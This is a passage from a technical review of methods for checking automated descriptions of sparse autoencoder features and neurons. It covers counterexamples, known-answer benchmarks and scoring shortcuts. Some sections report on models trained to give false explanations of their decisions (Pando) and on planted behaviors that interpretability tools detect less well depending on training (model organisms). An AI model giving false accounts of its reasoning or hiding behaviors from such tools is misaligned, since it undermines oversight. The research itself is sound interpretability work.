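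zᵢ = sign(xᵢ) · max(|xᵢ| − λ/2, 0)

where xᵢ is the size of the activation in that direction. The penalty takes λ/2 off every value and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. A cue loses little, because all of it lies in one direction. The varied content has only a little in each direction, so most of it disappears.

Suppose the cue has length 1, the varied part has an average squared length of 1, and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps a value of 0.8. If the varied part covers four directions, about half of its squared length remains. If it covers 100, its typical size in each direction is 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so only about 1.2% remains. Ma and colleagues prove that this share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and they derive a similar limit for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest values.

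The argument explains why an SAE may have no single feature for something that takes many forms, but it doesn't show that the part the SAE keeps must be a word. If the language model represented all reasoning with one shared direction, the SAE would keep that direction just as it keeps the cue. Real reasoning is also unlikely to vary evenly in every direction, and an SAE could learn features for its common patterns. Ma and colleagues treat the argument as motivation for their experiments, and it can't support more than that.

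### Counterexamples from a language model

The candidates that barely reacted to inserted tokens might respond to something more abstract. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini received the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages with the activation on each token, and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

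- Text without reasoning that contains the proposed pattern. It counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text.
- Paraphrases of the strongest reasoning passages that keep the meaning but change the wording. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round and stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had three successes of each kind. It then judged whether the feature represented reasoning.

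None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, and Gemini was highly confident about 236 of them. Another 126 features from the remaining configurations also failed. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of worked solutions. One feature that looked like a planning detector was active on instructions for wrapping china because they contained words such as "separately" and "individually".

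Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give statistics, three quarters needed no more than two rounds of search. This matters because a long enough search could make almost any feature fail. Suppose a feature tracked reasoning but missed 10% of faithful paraphrases. The chance of at least three misses would be 89% with fifty paraphrases but only 7% with ten. Occasional misses are therefore a poor explanation for most of the failures, although Gemini chose its wording to avoid the suspected pattern and so could find misses faster than chance.

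### Whether the standard is too strict

To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a candidate had to be active on reasoning and much less active elsewhere, not respond to phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and stay active when the wording changed. Ma and colleagues call this definition intentionally strict, and one may object that no single SAE feature could reasonably meet it. People usually reason in words, and a feature that detects the statement of a plan may be useful in reasoning even if it does not activate on plans worded differently. The model could also represent reasoning across many features, none of which would pass alone. Ma and colleagues accept both possibilities and apply their conclusion only to the claim that a single feature represents reasoning by itself.

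Some of the counterexamples are also open to dispute. One "non-reasoning" text describes working out whether a car's tires need air by finding the recommended pressure on the door and deciding which tire looks low. This is practical reasoning about a simple matter. Some paraphrases leave out the reasoning they were meant to preserve. The original passages for feature 491 contain deliberation about which ethical issues to consider, but one paraphrase only states the conclusion that biased data is a major risk, so a feature for deliberation should be inactive on it. Gemini wrote the hypotheses, the texts and the verdicts. The experiments also did not include a feature already known to track a meaning, and the pass rate of zero is hard to interpret without evidence that some feature could pass.

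The objection is strong against concluding that these features have nothing to do with reasoning, but weaker against concluding that "reasoning" is a bad label for them. A label should at least predict what the features do on clear examples. A test item for explainers needs only clear examples, so it can leave out any text if careful readers would disagree about whether it shows reasoning.

### From activations to effects

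In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested a random sample of 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 with GPT-4. They checked whether each neuron was inactive on text that fit its description or active on text that didn't, and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when they paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions contained real information, but their errors were often strange. A neuron described as detecting color words was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta", and was also active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

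A simple classifier trained on the activations of the 16 neurons with the most similar descriptions raised F1 to 0.73, while one trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Sixteen neurons evidently carry enough information to recognize many concepts, and choosing them by their descriptions added little.

A neuron's description can also suggest that the model uses the neuron to handle a concept. To test this, Huang and colleagues moved activations from one text to another. For example, if the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, they would run it again with a neuron's activation copied from "The year after 2000 is". If the model used that neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. They used tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. They chose groups of neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions, by how well their activations matched the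 relevant words, and at random.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones. Those chosen by descriptions about numbers had somewhat more effect than random ones, but much less than those chosen by their match with the words. The success of that last method shows that the tasks could detect neurons with an effect, but Huang and colleagues never found a task on which changing a single neuron redirected the answer. Their results are evidence against using these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. They don't show that each description is wrong about what its neuron responds to, since a neuron may detect a number correctly and play no part in a given calculation.

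Ma and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three of their candidate features, amplifying each while the model answered difficult questions. On a science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, depending on the feature. On 30 competition problems, the number of correct answers fell from eight to six with one feature and to three with another, and didn't change with the third. Their summary describes the changes as minimal, which doesn't fit the larger drops. The intervention added twice the feature's highest activation, enough to disrupt the model whatever the feature represents. An accuracy of 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably failing to produce usable answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the features take part in reasoning.

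Causal tests remain uncommon for SAE features. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera describes current validation as "largely correlational and ad hoc" and proposes comparing the model with and without a feature on one input after another, using statistics that let researchers stop at any point without raising the false-alarm rate. Such a test can show that a feature is necessary for some behavior. To test the obvious reading, researchers still have to choose a behavior on which that reading and the feature's actual function differ.

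### Finding failures without a description

When a feature is inactive on a text that fits its description, either the description or the feature may be at fault. To separate the two, Tian and colleagues have a language model imitate excerpts that activate the feature, without showing it the description. Feature sensitivity, their measure from the hand audits, is the share of these imitations that activate the feature. In early trials, they also gave the model an automatically generated description, and fewer of the new texts activated the feature. They suspect that the descriptions were too general.

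Sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. A separate set of smaller SAEs, of seven types, showed the same trend. One known cause is feature absorption. For example, a general feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature and lowers its sparsity penalty by using only that one. The "sta" feature from the hand audits, which was inactive on "state", looks like an example of absorption.

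Low sensitivity identifies features whose obvious reading is too broad, but high sensitivity does not confirm the reading. For example, the invented feature that is active on commands has only recipes as its top examples. A model asked for similar texts would write more recipes full of commands. The feature would be active on nearly all of them, so its sensitivity would be close to 1 even though the reading "verbs for preparing food" is wrong.

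Exposing that error requires a text that resembles the recipes but contains no commands, or one full of commands that has nothing to do with food. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for the first kind, sentences that resemble a feature's activating ones but don't activate it. These falsify broad explanations more effectively than unrelated sentences do. They also divide each explanation into components and revise it repeatedly, so that a feature with several patterns doesn't end up with one vague phrase. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, use an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results.

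Discriminating texts can also come from comparing a feature with its closest neighbors in the same SAE. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand and found that 101 of them had the label "plural nouns". McCann proposes taking two similar features and collecting one set of texts that activate only the first and another set that activate only the second. A description that fits both features equally well cannot distinguish the two sets. This test is still a proposal, but it could show what a corrected description leaves out.

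### Storing a broken reading as a test case

Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct is an example of how to turn such a failure into a test item. Ma and colleagues print three of its strongest examples, from word problems about marbles, cookies and stamps. In each, the writer says "I need to" and then works out which calculation to do.

Several people who have seen only the top examples should first write down what they think the feature detects. They might well write "planning how to solve a simple arithmetic problem", especially since the printed excerpts begin just after the point where the word "First" would have appeared. But if they write "the phrase *I need to*", the feature is not a counterintuitive case, even if the label "reasoning" fits it badly. The label that Ma and colleagues refuted came from comparing two corpora, and people reading the examples might never have chosen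 it. Many of their 374 failures may therefore be excluded at this stage.

In its corrected description, Gemini concluded that feature 4010 is active on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", with an activation of about 677 both in careful planning and in talk about chores. This description is precise enough for a program to apply. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* explores an automatic method that writes descriptions in a similar form, as short token sequences with gaps. According to the paper, this method takes much less compute than describing features in ordinary English, but its descriptions are less expressive.

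The expected reading and the corrected description disagree about these texts, which Gemini wrote and Ma and colleagues ran through the model:

| Text | Arithmetic planning predicts | "First, I need to" predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First, I need to wipe the table", followed by remarks about crumbs and paper towels | Inactive | Active | Active |
| "First, I need to unlock the front door", followed by remarks about the key | Inactive | Active | Active |
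| "Start by noting the 7 marbles", followed by the addition of two more | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Nine cookies divided among three people, without the phrase | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The test needs both the chores and the sums. An explainer could pass on the chores alone by writing "first-person statements about any task", and on the sums alone by writing almost anything unrelated to arithmetic. The paraphrases are also fair here because they keep every step of the calculation.

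The texts about chores do have a flaw. Gemini put "truly", "just" and "we" into all three of those it wrote for this feature, perhaps because they were among the feature's top tokens. One of these words could be contributing to the activation. Shorter texts that differ by a word or two would settle this:

- First, I need to wipe the table.
- First, you need to wipe the table.
- Next, I need to wipe the table.
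- I need to wipe the table first.

According to the corrected description, only the first sentence should activate the feature. If "Next" activates it as strongly as "First" does, the description is too narrow.

Feature 13167 in the same SAE raises a further doubt because Gemini gave it almost the same description, although its top examples are about AI and search queries instead of word problems. The two features may be near duplicates, or each may depend on a detail that Gemini missed. McCann's method would be to look for texts that activate only one of them. If such texts exist, the stored description should account for the difference.

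Gemini had also seen the activations when it wrote the correction, so the texts that contradicted the old reading can't be used to confirm the new one. Someone who hasn't seen the activations should write new texts from the two descriptions, perhaps 20 in each direction. If the corrected description is right about all 20 in one direction, its error rate on texts of that kind is below 14%, with 95% confidence. If 677 is close to the feature's maximum, the limits that Ma and colleagues used would count a text as active above about 339 and inactive below about 34, and would exclude the weak activations in between.

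The item also needs a matched control, such as a feature that has similar word problems among its top examples but stays active however the arithmetic is worded. None of the features that Ma and colleagues tested qualified as a general reasoning detector, but a control only has to fit its own, narrower expected reading, so a feature for division problems would do. The stored record contains the model, layer and feature number, the exact excerpts that an explainer will see, the readers' descriptions, the corrected description, the new texts with their measured activations, and the same information for the control.

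## Artificial features with a known answer

Even after careful testing, the corrected description of feature 4010 is an inference from a limited number of texts, and the next text could contradict it. An artificial feature avoids this problem because its builder chooses the rule first and derives the activations from it. The builder can also choose examples that mislead readers, though the published sets seldom include examples chosen for that purpose.

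### OpenAI's neuron puzzles

Bills and colleagues made 19 neuron puzzles for their 2023 work. Each puzzle has sentences with hand-written activations that fit a chosen role, the correct explanation, and some false ones. No network produced the activations, but the explainer receives them with the sentences as it would for a real neuron. A false explanation is an expected reading only if people actually give it. The human baseline came from one person, Rajan Troll, so it can't show whether readers agree on an expected reading.

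In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) gave the puzzles to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with five different prompts. For each prompt, each model wrote three explanations per puzzle. Lee and colleagues then compared the explanations with the correct answers by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations).

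| Prompt | What the explainer sees | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Every token with its activation | 0.8418 | 0.8560 |
| Summary | The text and a list of the most active tokens | 0.8495 | 0.8657 |
| Highlight | The text with brackets around those tokens | 0.8414 | 0.8601 |
| Highlight and summary | Both the brackets and the list | 0.8514 | 0.8636 |
| Highlight, summary and values | The same, with activations for the listed tokens | 0.8490 | 0.8640 |

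The averages range from 0.841 to 0.866, and with only 19 puzzles the differences are of borderline statistical significance. Scores on this measure also fall within a very narrow range. Lee and colleagues used it to compare GPT-3.5's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons with OpenAI's own. Similarity averaged 0.82 to 0.85 for random neurons, most of which OpenAI's method explains poorly, and 0.88 to 0.90 for the 1,000 neurons it explains best. Each comparison was between two descriptions of the same neuron, so unrelated descriptions might score lower.

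An embedding mostly reflects a text's subject and phrasing, and a near miss usually shares both with the correct explanation. "Years" and "years after 1900" would have similar embeddings, even though only the first includes 1850. If a correct explanation scores 0.90 and a near miss 0.86, solving one more of the 19 puzzles would raise the average by about 0.002, less than half the standard error of these averages. An average of 0.86 also doesn't show how many puzzles the explainer solved, since it could come from 19 near misses or from a roughly equal mix of correct and hopeless answers.

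### Functions with hidden exceptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a much larger set from the same year, contains 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of characters and 275 on words. The explainer can't see a function's code, but it can run the function on any input.

The word functions are the most like features. Of these, 140 respond to a single concept, such as winter sports, and 60 respond to either of two concepts. The other 75 apply a factual relation, such as giving the capital of a country. A language model called Vicuna-13B plays the part of each function. For a concept, its instructions are to answer 1 if the input is related to the concept and 0 otherwise, and the function's output is

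s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. The output therefore varies between 0 and 1, like an activation.

Fifty of the 75 relations have a hidden exception. One function gives the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". The obvious reading is "gives the capital of a country", and only South American countries show that it is wrong. Most of the exceptions concern a region or other meaningful category, but two depend on spelling. Both of these functions give the likely gender of a person's name, except for names that begin with T in one function and S in the other. They are an artificial counterpart to the SAE feature that responds to words beginning with "sta" but not to "state".

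The answer to a FIND function is less certain than the answer to a puzzle, because it depends on Vicuna following the rule. Vicuna did so 91.2% of the time on average across the relations. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, or about 6%, so Vicuna's mistakes may be more common than the exception. An explainer that gets one "undefined" has to test neighboring countries before it can tell whether the output is a mistake or the exception. A few of the concept functions are also weak. The one for hiking gave an average output of only 0.38 for words people had associated with hiking.

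### Choosing the right example

Schwettmann and colleagues first asked GPT-4 whether a description matched the true one. GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same, and it rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the version with the South American exception. So they switched to a multiple-choice test. A second model, the evaluator, reads the explainer's description and picks which of three input-output pairs fits it, such as Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. One pair comes from the function, and the other two come from other functions of the same type. Each function has ten such questions, and guessing would score about 0.33.

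The evaluator is a version of Vicuna trained for this task. Given the true descriptions, it chose correctly 99.8% of the time for relations and 98.1% for concepts. Its choices also agreed closely with those of human judges.

However, the choice is too easy to expose a missed exception. GPT-4 almost never found the exceptions and described those functions much as it described the plain ones, yet it scored slightly higher on relations with an exception than on relations without one. Only two of the ten questions involve the exception, so a description that omits it can still lead to eight correct answers. It may lead to the correct answer on the other two as well, because "Peru → undefined" is at least about a country, while the alternatives may be about gemstones or rivers. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest including more questions about the exception. Offering "Peru → Lima" as a wrong answer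 would also help, since an evaluator that relied on the expected reading would choose it.

### What experiments add

FIND also compares reading examples with running experiments. In one condition, the explainer received only ten inputs with their outputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated. In another, it chose all the inputs itself. In a third, it started with those ten examples and then ran its own tests.

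| Explainer and functions | Ten examples only | Experiments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concepts | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, relations | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, concepts | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, relations | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

When GPT-4 could run experiments as well as see examples, its score on concepts did not improve, but its score on relations rose from 0.74 to 0.92. It rarely found the exceptions, so most of that gain probably came from getting the general rule right. Models that ran experiments without seeing examples did badly on concepts because they tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds to arachnids. Two Llama-2 models often invented the function's outputs instead of running it, and their scores on concepts without examples were close to chance.

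GPT-4 missed the exceptions even though it had been told that the usual rule might not hold for some inputs. On average it exchanged only about four messages with a function before writing its description. Trying five countries at random would miss South America about 73% of the time, and trying twenty would miss it about 26% of the time. It would be better to list the regions of the world and try a country from each.

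Schwettmann and colleagues report that their best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. This figure covers very different tasks. GPT-4 wrote code that reproduced 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions, but its natural-language descriptions of the string functions scored 0.82. The 48% therefore does not estimate how often an explainer accepts a wrong but obvious reading. It also describes a model from 2023, and the agents of late 2026 are far better at designing and running tests.

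### Synthetic neurons for images

The same group soon applied the approach to vision models. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that uses GPT-4V to study these models' neurons. It can look up the 15 images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones, and measure how the neuron responds. To test a guess about bow ties, for example, it can compare the neuron's response to a bow tie on a pet with its response to one on a child.

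"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" checks MAIA against known answers using 85 synthetic neurons, built from software that finds a named object in an image. A neuron's activation is the software's confidence that the object is there. Some neurons respond to one thing, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or musical instruments. Others respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

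The dog neuron comes closest to a counterintuitive case. Its top images would all contain a dog, and a reader who ignored the leashes would label it "dogs". A photograph of a dog without a leash would expose the error. But leashes are easy to see, so many readers would probably mention them, and the neuron would then not be such a case. The software also limits the set to simple visible concepts, which leaves out the position and layout rules that mislead readers of text.

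Human judges saw the correct label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, an older system that only looks at top images, 73% of the time. On the quarter of the neurons that human experts also described, they preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' 53% of the time. The preferred description can still be wrong. For a neuron labeled "tail", the choice was between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly better, but it would wrongly exclude a rat's tail.

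Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on a few images. Confirmation bias is especially harmful in counterintuitive cases, because an agent that starts from the top examples and tests only images that fit its first guess will keep confirming the expected reading. For this reason, MAIA can prompt a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, to describe what a set of images has in common.

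Experiments also cost more than a single reading of the examples. Oikarinen ran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o on 100 real neurons from each of two vision models, which cost about $65 for the first model and $116 for the second. After the first run, about 10 neurons in the first model and 20 in the second had no description.

### Known answers inside models

More recent work puts the known answer inside a model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, uses SynthSAEBench-16k to check measures of SAE quality. It describes SynthSAEBench-16k as a synthetic model with 16,384 features, each a random direction. Some features form a hierarchy, and the rest are active independently. Researchers train an SAE on the synthetic activations, then measure how closely its directions match the planted ones and whether its features are active at the right times. The random directions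 have no connection with text, so an explainer has nothing to describe. To test explainers, someone would first have to tie each direction to a property of text, and could then choose properties that are easy to misread.

Another approach is to train a real language model to follow a rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues used decision trees as the rules. A decision tree reaches a decision by checking one input field after another. They trained 720 small models on trees that were one to four steps deep and could draw on ten labeled fields, and have since released more. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to give a false one.

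The false explanations in *Pando* come close to a counterintuitive case. As a made-up example, a model might approve loans according to income but explain every decision by the applicant's job. The expected reading would be that the model uses the job, and applicants whose job and income point to different decisions would test it. An explainer has to predict the model's decisions on new inputs, so repeating the false explanation would lower its score. According to a summary of *Pando* on LessWrong, gradient methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, beat a baseline given only inputs and outputs when the explanations were missing or false. The other methods that looked inside the model did poorly. But the task is to recover the rule that a whole model follows, which a method could do without describing any single feature correctly.

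Not all newer feature explainers are tested on features with known answers. *NeuronScope* tested its system on real neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and compared it with a version that lacked one component. It scored explanations by how well they predicted activations, and an explanation can score higher on this measure by stating the expected reading more precisely.

### A worked example

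A complete counterintuitive case can start from a rule about position. Suppose an artificial feature is active only on the fifth token of a text, whatever that token is:

f(p) = 10 if p = 5, and 0 otherwise

For simplicity, each word and punctuation mark counts as one token. In practice, the builder would use a particular model's tokenizer and have to decide whether a start-of-text marker counts as a position.

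To give the fifth tokens a common topic, the builder filters the corpus and keeps only texts whose fifth token names a musical instrument. If one text in 5,000 passes, finding twenty takes about 100,000 texts, which is little work for a program. A second filter removes any text that mentions another instrument, because the feature would be inactive on that word and a reader could see that the obvious reading fails. The remaining examples look like this, with the feature active on "cello", "trumpet" and "piano":

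- She carried the old cello up four flights.
- He never sold his trumpet, even in the lean years.
- Rain had warped the piano beyond repair.

The expected reading is "musical instruments". To confirm it, the builder shows the twenty texts to several people and discards the item if they notice the position. On these texts, "musical instruments" and "the fifth token" predict the same activation at every token, but new texts separate them:

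| Text | "Musical instruments" predicts activity on | "The fifth token" predicts activity on |
|---|---|---|
| She carried the old sofa up four flights. | Nothing | "sofa" |
| Yesterday she carried the old cello up four flights. | "cello" | "old" |
| The cello was out of tune. | "cello" | "of" |
| It rained. She carried the old cello home. | "cello" | "carried" |

The first text changes the topic but not the position, and the second does the reverse. The second also rules out the description "the thing that someone carries or owns", which would fit the sofa. The fourth distinguishes the fifth token of the text from the fifth token of each sentence.

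The test questions have to be about individual tokens. The feature is active somewhere in every text of five or more tokens, so detection scoring, which uses whole excerpts, would have almost no inactive excerpts to include.

The matched control is a second artificial feature that really is active on the names of musical instruments. Its activations on the filtered texts are identical to those of the first feature, so both items can use the same twenty examples. An explainer that only reads examples can then get both items right only by luck, because the evidence is the same but the correct answers differ. The pair therefore tests whether an explainer runs experiments. To make the pair solvable by reading alone, the builder can choose control examples in which the instruments appear in varied positions. A careful reader might then notice that the active word always comes fifth in one set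 but not in the other.

The feature can be a short program like FIND's functions, or the builder can plant it in a network. Consider a simplified first layer that receives the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position, with no attention or normalization. A neuron with input weights w and threshold b has the activation

a = max(0, w · (token + position) − b)

Suppose the builder chooses w so that the position contributes 12 at the fifth token and at most 4 elsewhere, while every token in the vocabulary contributes between −3 and 3. With b = 8, the neuron's activation is between 1 and 7 at the fifth token. Elsewhere the sum is at most 7, so the neuron is always inactive. The rule holds for every possible text, and the builder can check it from the weights alone. The activation now also varies with the token, as in a real neuron, so the builder must recheck which texts produce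 the highest activations.

Unlike the puzzles, FIND's functions and the synthetic vision neurons, a planted neuron can also have an effect on the model's output that its examples don't reveal. The builder could make a neuron in the last layer activate on tokens that precede years and choose its output vector so that it lowers the logits of years. Its examples would suggest that it predicts years, as with the suppression neuron in GPT-2, but the builder would know its direct effect from the start.

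### Whether artificial cases are realistic enough

The main objection to such cases is that an explainer that does well on them may still do badly on real features, which are often messier. The fifth-token rule has no exceptions and no weak, unrelated activations, and it does only one thing.

The best evidence for this concern comes from model organisms, which are models trained to show an unusual behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, using seven training techniques. They made another 96 by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They tried to detect the behaviors with four interpretability methods, including steering and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

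Success depended strongly on the training objective, the behavior, the type of model and how the researchers generated the training data. Some models showed the behavior more strongly than others, which could explain some of these differences, but substantial variation remained after Szablewski and colleagues controlled for that. A chart in the LessWrong summary of *The Model Organism Lottery* covers three behaviors, one of them concerning Italian food. For each, activation oracles identified the behavior far more often after some training methods than after others, even though the models showed it equally strongly.

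Researchers usually make a model organism by training a finished model further on examples of the behavior. Mixing those examples into the model's earlier training is more realistic, and it often made the behavior harder to detect, as did distillation. Results from the usual method may therefore overstate how well the tools work. The experiments show that the way researchers plant a behavior can change a test's result. But they concern behaviors of whole models, and none of the four methods produces descriptions of features from examples, so it remains unclear how much this matters for feature explainers.

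Artificial cases can also be unrealistically hard. A good explainer should use what researchers know about real features, and it might not look for a rule as arbitrary as "capitals, except in South America". An explainer that tests every possible exception would do better on FIND, but might waste most of its effort when explaining real features. The fifth-token rule is more realistic because real models contain neurons that track position.

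Only artificial cases offer certain answers, and only if researchers build the model by hand as well as generate the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) makes this point about methods that score how much each input contributed to a model's output. Researchers often generate data by a known rule, train a model on it and treat the rule as the correct answer. But many different models can fit the same data, so the trained model may have learned something else.

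The more realistic a test case is, the less certain researchers can be about what it does. The builder of a hand-written program or a neuron with chosen weights knows exactly what it does. The builder of a FIND function knows the instructions given to Vicuna, but Vicuna sometimes fails to follow them. For a trained model organism, researchers know which behavior they trained and can measure it, but they don't know which internal parts produce it. For a natural feature, they have to infer the function from experiments.

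Failures on artificial cases are therefore more informative than successes. An explainer that can test new texts but still describes the fifth-token feature as "musical instruments" has failed to check an obvious alternative, and real features need that check just as much. An explainer that gets the answer right may still fail on a feature with several functions and noisy activations. Schwettmann and colleagues similarly describe FIND as a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities.

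The results of Szablewski and colleagues are also a reason to build each rule in more than one way. The fifth-token rule could be built as a program, as a neuron with chosen weights, and as a behavior that a small model learns in training. An explainer that succeeds on only one version may be responding to how the feature was built. If it succeeds on all three, this is much less likely, although the trained version would need its own measurements to confirm that the model had learned the rule.

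## Whether the scoring can register a wrong description

A feature with a known answer is no use as a test case if the right and wrong descriptions agree on every scoring item. For example, the invented recipe feature is active on verbs that give a command, but its expected reading is "verbs for preparing food". Suppose that each test below has 50 active excerpts and 50 inactive ones, that the random text contains no commands or cooking, and that the scorer applies both descriptions without error.

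| Active excerpts | Inactive excerpts | "Verbs that give a command" | "Verbs for preparing food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Random text | 100% | 100% |
| Recipes | Cooking verbs that give no command | 100% | 50% |
| Commands unrelated to food | Random text | 100% | 50% |
| Commands unrelated to food | Cooking verbs that give no command | 100% | 0% |

The cooking verbs that give no command are hard negatives, texts that resemble the top examples but don't activate the feature. The wrong reading predicts that the feature will activate on them, and it fails to predict activation on commands unrelated to food. A test needs both kinds of text, because the description "instructions for cooking" is also wrong but would get a perfect score on hard negatives alone.

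### What standard tests leave out

EleutherAI draws the active examples for detection scoring from across the activation range but picks the twenty inactive examples at random. The inactive examples will therefore seldom include a hard negative, just as OpenAI's five random excerpts would seldom include "2001".

Asking people whether a description fits the top examples is an even weaker test. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), it measures only recall, the share of strongly active inputs that the description covers. On the recipes, "verbs for preparing food" and "English text" both have perfect recall.

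*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the description will probably leave out the condition. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some descriptions into regular expressions (search patterns) and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half the descriptions were almost perfect, with an F1 score of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The method suits descriptions simple enough to become a search pattern, so these proportions may not hold for sparse autoencoder features in general.

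Even a search for hard negatives, like the one in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* by Ma and colleagues, can't find a text that contains "Tom" without "Hello" if the corpus has none, so someone has to write one.

### Scores that need no description

Even good negative examples are little use if a scorer can work out the answers without the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for cues that make this possible in public scoring data.

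Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Chen randomly sampled 500 of the SAE's features and examined their 1,001 scoring runs by language models. Each run has about 20 active excerpts and five inactive ones. The software cuts each active excerpt to 17 tokens around the highest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of them, and that token is nearly always marked. In inactive excerpts, the software uses a random number generator to choose which tokens to mark, but it resets the generator to the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every inactive excerpt and almost never on the ninth token.

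Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and accepts an excerpt whenever its ninth token is marked. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts, was 0.979. The language models, which read the descriptions, averaged 0.838.

The number of marked tokens can also reveal whether an excerpt is active. In active excerpts, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the highest activation, an average of 1.9 tokens. In inactive excerpts, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in a typical active excerpt, an average of 3.6. A rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969.

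Neuronpedia doesn't record which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the inferred seed is wrong, the rebuilt marks in the inactive excerpts are in the wrong places. With those places chosen at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be due to chance. The result for the counting rule is firmer because it doesn't depend on the seed.

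Other public data have giveaways of their own:

| Scoring data | Rule that ignores the description | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, 12 Gemma-2-2B features | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Fuzzing items built with current Delphi code, 50 features | Accept unless the 25th token has a mark | 0.978 | Not measured |
| OpenAI simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

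The last row gives correlations. The rule uses only the order of the texts in OpenAI's files, which list each neuron's five top texts first. GPT-4 did not see that order, so the result shows a weakness in the data but does not suggest that GPT-4 exploited it.

The fuzzing scorers don't seem to have relied on the ninth token either. Among the first 50 features, each of three language models judged 16 excerpts on which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer. Eleven were active excerpts without a mark on that token, and each model accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were inactive excerpts with a mark there, and the models rejected all five. Sixteen excerpts are too few to be sure. The models may have used the number of marks, since they tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule worked well.

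The risk is greater for a scorer trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored excerpts to predict which tokens are active, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, 83% as much.

### Random windows and better baselines

Chen recommends cutting excerpts at random, so that the peak can fall anywhere, and drawing the marks in inactive excerpts from the same distribution as those in active ones. A rule that uses only the marks is then limited by

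balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of marks. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With identical distributions, no such rule can do better than 0.5. Chen derived this remedy for the marks but did not build a test with it.

Chen cut 64-token windows at random for 49 features and used them for simulation scoring. One scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled between features. The best rule that guesses one fixed position for every feature reached 0.015. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models were using the descriptions.

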